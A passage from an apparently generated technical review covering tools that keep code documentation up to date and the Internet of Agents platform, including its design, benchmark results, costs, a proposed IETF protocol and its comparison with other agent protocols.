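The comparisons above do not test this, because they all used fixed versions of the code. Yang and colleagues do not describe a way to update DocAgent's pages, and Hoang and colleagues leave tracking changes over time to future work.

Pages can contradict each other even when they are new. Bae and colleagues used a model to judge linked pairs of pages from existing systems, and it found contradictions in an average of 13% of them. MemDocAgent splits each draft into claims and checks them against the pages for related code, which reduced contradictions by about three quarters. This could catch a conflict between `ask_user` and `clean_input` when MemDocAgent first writes their pages. The system would need to check `ask_user` again after the change to catch a conflict that arises later.

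Some 2026 work treats updating as a task in its own right. *DocSync* (2026) defines it as finding the most probable new text D*:

D* = argmax_D P(D | C_new, D_old, K, ΔC)

Here C_new is the new code, D_old is the old documentation, ΔC is the set of changes and K is related material, including the code's dependencies. A second step checks the draft against the source code. This should help a model correct the `ask_user` page, but the formula does not determine which pages need correcting.

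*Code Comprehensor* (2026) addresses that problem more directly. When code changes, its system, CodeScribe, finds all the affected "root methods", the methods where a chain of calls begins. It then has the model revise their documentation and any summaries based on it. A change in a called method can therefore lead to updated documentation higher up the chain, which RepoAgent's rule prevents. Teams can run CodeScribe weekly or with every change.

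Two other projects start from pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit for review. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026) uses them to suggest specific edits to a project's introductory page, without scanning the whole codebase each time. *CODENS* (2026) builds documentation from a project's history of pull requests, and criticises earlier systems for using only a single snapshot of the code. Both designs make outdated documentation less likely, but neither paper directly compares its system with RepoAgent on changing code.

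### The state of the code

RepoAgent's code has not changed since the developers released version 0.2.0 on 23 December 2024, according to a spring 2026 record on ecosyste.ms. Luo made more than half of its 202 commits. Interest grew after development stopped, with the repository's stars rising from 564 in March 2025 to 926 in March 2026. At that point it also had 129 forks (copies that other users made) and 11 open issues.

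*RepoRepair* (2026), which cites RepoAgent and DocAgent as earlier work, generates documentation for functions and files to help a model locate faults before repairing them.

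## How does Internet of Agents connect agents from different developers, and does it help?

Unlike ProAgent and RepoAgent, which each do one kind of job, Internet of Agents (IoA) is a platform on which other people's agents can work together on almost any job. Chen and colleagues designed it to avoid the three limits they had criticised in earlier frameworks. A wrapper lets outside agents join, a server connects agents on different devices, and language models choose the team and steer the conversation.

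### One task from start to finish

Each agent connects to the central server through a client, a program with its own language model. The client registers a description of the agent's skills, which the server converts into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. A search can then find a suitable agent even if the query and the description use different words.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the process with the task of writing a research paper. The client of an agent that specialises in AI research receives the task, and the work goes as follows:

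1. The client calls `search_client` with a list of keywords, such as "Paper Writing" and "LLM Expert". The server returns four agents.
2. The client picks an agent with access to scholarly databases and another that specialises in academic writing. It calls `launch_group_chat` to open a chat with them.
3. The three discuss the paper, and the database agent takes on the literature review.
4. The database agent needs help with PDF files, so its client searches again and opens a smaller chat with a PDF specialist.
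5. The results return to the main chat, where the agents edit the paper together and review it.

By default, a client can make ten tool calls while it forms a team. After that, IoA makes it open a chat with the partners it has. If it names no partners, its own agent does the task alone.

Only one agent speaks at a time. The model in the speaker's client reads the conversation and decides both who speaks next and what state the chat enters:

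(s_{t+1}, c_{t+1}) = f(M_t, s_t)

Here M_t is the set of messages so far, s is the state of the chat, c is the client that speaks next and f is the model's decision. There are five states:

- **Discussion:** the agents exchange ideas and clarify the task.
- **Synchronous task assignment:** one or more agents get a task, and the chat stops until they finish.
- **Asynchronous task assignment:** agents get tasks, and the chat continues while they work.
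- **Pause and trigger:** the chat waits for particular asynchronous tasks to finish.
- **Conclusion:** the chat ends with a final answer.

An outside agent needs just one function to join:

```python
def run(task_desc: str) -> str
```

The function that connects an agent accepts a task as text and returns a text summary of what the agent did. This makes joining easy, but an agent such as AutoGPT never takes part in the chat itself. The model in its client writes its chat messages and the task description, then reports the result. With this function, AutoGPT can't ask a question halfway through a task, and the other agents see only its summary.

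### What sub-teams save

If every agent in a group of n can talk to every other, the group has n(n − 1)/2 channels, so six agents have 15. If the six agents instead form one group of four and one of three, with one agent in both, the groups have six and three channels, nine in total.

Splitting the agents into two groups gives each model less text to process, since a message in the group of three reaches two other agents instead of five. It does not reduce the number of network connections, because all messages pass through the server. The reduction in text depends on how well the task divides. If the two groups often need each other's details, the shared agent has to keep passing them on.

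### GAIA: different tools

Chen and colleagues ran four experiments, mostly with a GPT-4 model from November 2023. The first used GAIA, a set of questions that each have one short correct answer but may require web searches, calculations and several steps of reasoning. IoA connected four ReAct agents, each with one tool: a web browser, a code interpreter, a search tool for the Wikidata database or a downloader for YouTube transcripts.

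The public validation set has 165 questions, according to *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), with 53, 86 and 26 at the three levels of difficulty. Converted from percentages, the numbers of correct answers were:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 11 | 5 | 0 | 16 (9.70%) |
| FRIDAY, a single agent | 24 | 30 | 3 | 57 (34.55%) |
| AutoGen | 29 | 33 | 3 | 65 (39.39%) |
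| IoA | 27 | 35 | 4 | 66 (40.00%) |

Chen and colleagues credit IoA's collaboration mechanisms for its lead on GAIA over AutoGen, Microsoft's multi-agent framework, but the lead is a single question, or 0.6 percentage points. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) reports eight GAIA runs for each of two versions of a small model. The standard deviation between runs was 3.5 percentage points for one version and 1.9 for the other. Both are several times IoA's lead, so the result is a tie.

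The experiment also lacks the most useful comparison, a single ReAct agent with all four tools, so we can't tell how much the conversation between agents added beyond the tools. Chen and colleagues adapted the browser and code tools from AutoGen, so even the two leading systems shared much of their tooling.

A score of 40% is now low. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) lists scores of about 67% for OpenAI's Deep Research, 73% for Manus and 75% for Genspark on GAIA's validation questions, which IoA used. The answers to those questions are public, so an agent that browses the web could find them. The organisers have closed the validation leaderboard as "no longer informative". On the official leaderboard for the separate test questions, an entry from June 2026 answered 93.36% correctly.

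Scores in Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* depend heavily on the backend model. The same agent program answered 36.36% of the 165 questions with DeepSeek V3 and 64.85% with Claude Opus 4. The top accuracy in a later Princeton table, *Benchmark: GAIA*, is 79.2%.

### Open-ended tasks: agents from different developers

In the second experiment, the only one to join independently developed agents, Chen and colleagues connected AutoGPT to Open Interpreter, which runs code on the user's computer. They assembled 153 tasks in research, coding, mathematics and everyday life, such as comparing three smartphones or planning a week of vegan meals. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and a system won only if GPT-4 chose its answer both times.

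| IoA against | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT alone | 76.5% | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Open Interpreter alone | 63.4% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| AutoGen | 53.6% | 25.5% | 20.9% |

The paper's introduction gives IoA's win rate over the single agents as 66 to 76%, which doesn't match the 63.4% in the results. IoA did worst in coding against the stronger opponents, losing 30.0% of the tasks to Open Interpreter and 33.3% to AutoGen.

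This is the best evidence that IoA helps, but it has weaknesses. The judge was the same GPT-4 model that IoA used, and no human checked its verdicts on these tasks. IoA always ends with a written conclusion, while AutoGPT and Open Interpreter were asked for one only after they finished, so IoA may have won some comparisons on presentation. IoA also cost more per task than either agent alone, so a fairer test would give each agent the same budget as IoA, perhaps for several attempts or a round of checking.

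Chen and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 in the clients with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they had trained on IoA's earlier conversations. AutoGPT and Open Interpreter still used GPT-4 to carry out the tasks. This version of IoA beat AutoGPT in 70.6% of tasks and Open Interpreter in 54.9%. Against AutoGen, it won 44.4% and lost 32.7%. A small model can apparently manage the conversation between agents, although the training conversations came from tasks in the same paper and may have overlapped with the test.

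### RoCoBench: different views and abilities

RoCoBench tests whether simulated robots can cooperate when each sees or reaches only part of a scene. In one task, two robots hold a cabinet open while a third takes out the cups. IoA used no outside agents on this benchmark. Two clients discussed each move, and the benchmark's software turned their conclusions into robot actions.

The main comparison was with Roco Dialog, a system that RoCoBench's developers built for these tasks. IoA succeeded more often on four of the five tasks and equally often on the fifth:

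| Task | Roco Dialog | IoA |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Sweep | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Sandwich | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Sort | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Rope | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Chen and colleagues report ten runs per task for both systems, so the difference on the sweeping task is one run. The 0.75 is odd, because ten pass-or-fail runs can't average that. Still, three perfect scores are a good result for a general framework. They support IoA's way of organising a conversation, but they aren't evidence of how well it connects agents from different developers.

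### Question answering: different knowledge

In the fourth experiment, agents answered questions with evidence from Wikipedia and Google. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and tried three arrangements. Two agents each had one source, two agents both had both sources, or three agents all had both. The shares of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4, were:

| System | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average |
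|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.902 | 0.692 | 0.566 | 0.284 | 0.611 |
| IoA, two agents, separate sources | 0.803 | 0.708 | 0.478 | 0.449 | 0.610 |
| IoA, two agents, shared sources | 0.820 | 0.671 | 0.586 | 0.530 | 0.652 |
| IoA, three agents, shared sources | 0.908 | 0.682 | 0.575 | 0.519 | 0.671 |

Chen and colleagues' claim that IoA matches or exceeds GPT-4 on every dataset holds only if one picks the best arrangement for each dataset after seeing the results. No single arrangement matched or exceeded GPT-4 on all of them, though the version with three agents fell short only on Natural Questions. It is also unclear from the paper whether GPT-4 could search the same sources. If it couldn't, access to evidence may explain part of IoA's advantage.

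The comparison between the two-agent versions matters more for IoA's purpose. Agents with separate sources averaged 0.610, against 0.652 when both could search everything, so conversation didn't fully make up for the missing access. But agents that belong to different companies often can't share their data. For them, the relevant comparison is with a single IoA agent using one source, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

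### Finding the right partners

None of these experiments required searching through many agents. Chen and colleagues tested that separately, with 625 tasks and 1,500 imaginary agent profiles, all written by GPT-4. When IoA formed a first team, it recruited the exact agents intended for the task 41.4% of the time. The figure rose to 64.9% when any of the ten most similar profiles counted as a match. When it formed sub-teams, on a different set of tasks, the figures were 59.7% and 81.8%.

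Exact match is a somewhat strict measure, since another agent might do the job equally well. But the test was also easy in that one model wrote all the profiles in a similar style, and every profile was accurate by definition. Real developers would describe their agents less consistently and might exaggerate.

### The cost of conversation

On the open-ended tasks, AutoGPT alone cost $0.39 per task and Open Interpreter $0.16. In IoA, their costs fell to $0.33 and $0.13 because each did only part of the work. The conversation between their clients added $0.53, bringing the total to $0.99.

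Chen and colleagues found that the agents often repeated or rephrased earlier messages. This happened most after asynchronous assignments, when the next decision depended on results that had not yet arrived and the models sometimes failed to pause the chat. When the researchers removed the repetitions by hand, the conversation cost fell to $0.28 and the total to $0.74, which is still more than the $0.55 it would cost to run both agents separately on the whole task.

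They suggested that developers had trained language models to be good chatbots, which doesn't necessarily make them efficient colleagues. Several of them soon worked on this problem. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optima*, had small Llama 3 models hold many conversations about the same task, scored the conversations and trained the models on the best ones. The score for a conversation was:

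R = R_task − λ_token R_token + λ_loss / R_loss

R_task measures how good the answer is. R_token is the length of the conversation relative to the longest one for that task, and it lowers the score of long conversations. R_loss is lower when the original model assigns the text a higher probability, which discourages the agents from inventing a private code. The two λ values set how much length and readability count.

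The gains were largest when each of two agents held half of the necessary information. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which the IoA team had also used, the best trained pair scored 74.2 with about 55 tokens per question, while an untrained pair in a standard debate format scored 25.9 with about 544. Training helped less on a set of difficult mathematics problems, where the best trained pair scored 30.4. A single untrained model scored 35.7 by taking a majority vote over eight answers, but it used nearly ten times as many tokens.

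Optima trained two copies of one model, without tools, which is a very different setup from IoA's mixture of agents. But Optima's method might suit IoA's clients, since the clients' models handle the conversation and a developer can train those models without changing the agents behind the clients.

### From research code to a proposed standard

OpenBMB published IoA's code with ready-made packages for the server, the client, AutoGPT and Open Interpreter, and a guide to running agents on several devices. The sample request is for a report on Microsoft's revenue and lists AutoGPT and Open Interpreter as team members. If the user leaves the team-member field empty, the agent decides whether to form a team.

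In July 2025, two of IoA's researchers and an engineer from China Telecom proposed turning the design into an internet protocol. They submitted *Internet of Agents Protocol (IoA Protocol) for Heterogeneous Agent Collaboration* (Yang, Liu and Wang, 2025) as an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one was an individual proposal, not a standard. Drafts last at most six months, and this version was due to expire on 21 January 2026.

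The draft keeps the five states, the nested teams and most of the message format. Yang, Liu and Wang acknowledge that in the original design, the whole network may fail if the central server does. As a remedy, they suggest future work on a distributed directory modelled partly on the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses. They also leave for future work ways to match agents that use different words for the same skill.

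### How IoA compares with other agent protocols

The draft compares IoA with Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in April 2025. An A2A agent publishes an "AgentCard" that describes its capabilities, and other software uses the card to find the agent and send it tasks. Yang, Liu and Wang consider A2A suitable for simple, standardised requests. They argue that A2A lacks built-in support for changing the course of a conversation or forming sub-teams, and that the two protocols could work together.

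Their account of the difference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that these features belong in a protocol. A developer can use A2A to carry messages and leave team formation to the agents' own software, where it is easier to change. IoA's experiments never compared the two approaches.

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) mainly connects a model to tools and data. AGNTCY, which Cisco started, is closer to IoA and also calls its general aim an "Internet of Agents". It includes a directory for finding agents and a system for verifying their identity. The non-profit Linux Foundation now hosts A2A, MCP and AGNTCY as open-source projects, which gives competing companies a neutral place to develop them.

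### Can agents trust each other's descriptions?

IoA searches for agents using descriptions supplied by the agents or their developers. An agent that overstates its skills could therefore be given work it can't do, and a malicious one could join a chat to mislead the others or collect information. The architecture includes a security module to check outside agents and control what they may do, but Chen and colleagues say the current version makes little use of it.

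Yang, Liu and Wang go further in their draft, proposing that agents and servers prove their identity with digital tokens before registering or exchanging messages. Messages would be encrypted in transit. For sensitive uses such as medicine, they also propose finer control over what each agent may access. These measures cannot establish whether an agent's description is true.

Each IoA client keeps a record of past partners, and its model is given this record when it chooses a team. Chen and colleagues intended the record to include how well each collaboration went, so a client could learn to avoid an agent that had failed it before. But each client keeps its own record, so an unreliable agent could still fail every new partner once.
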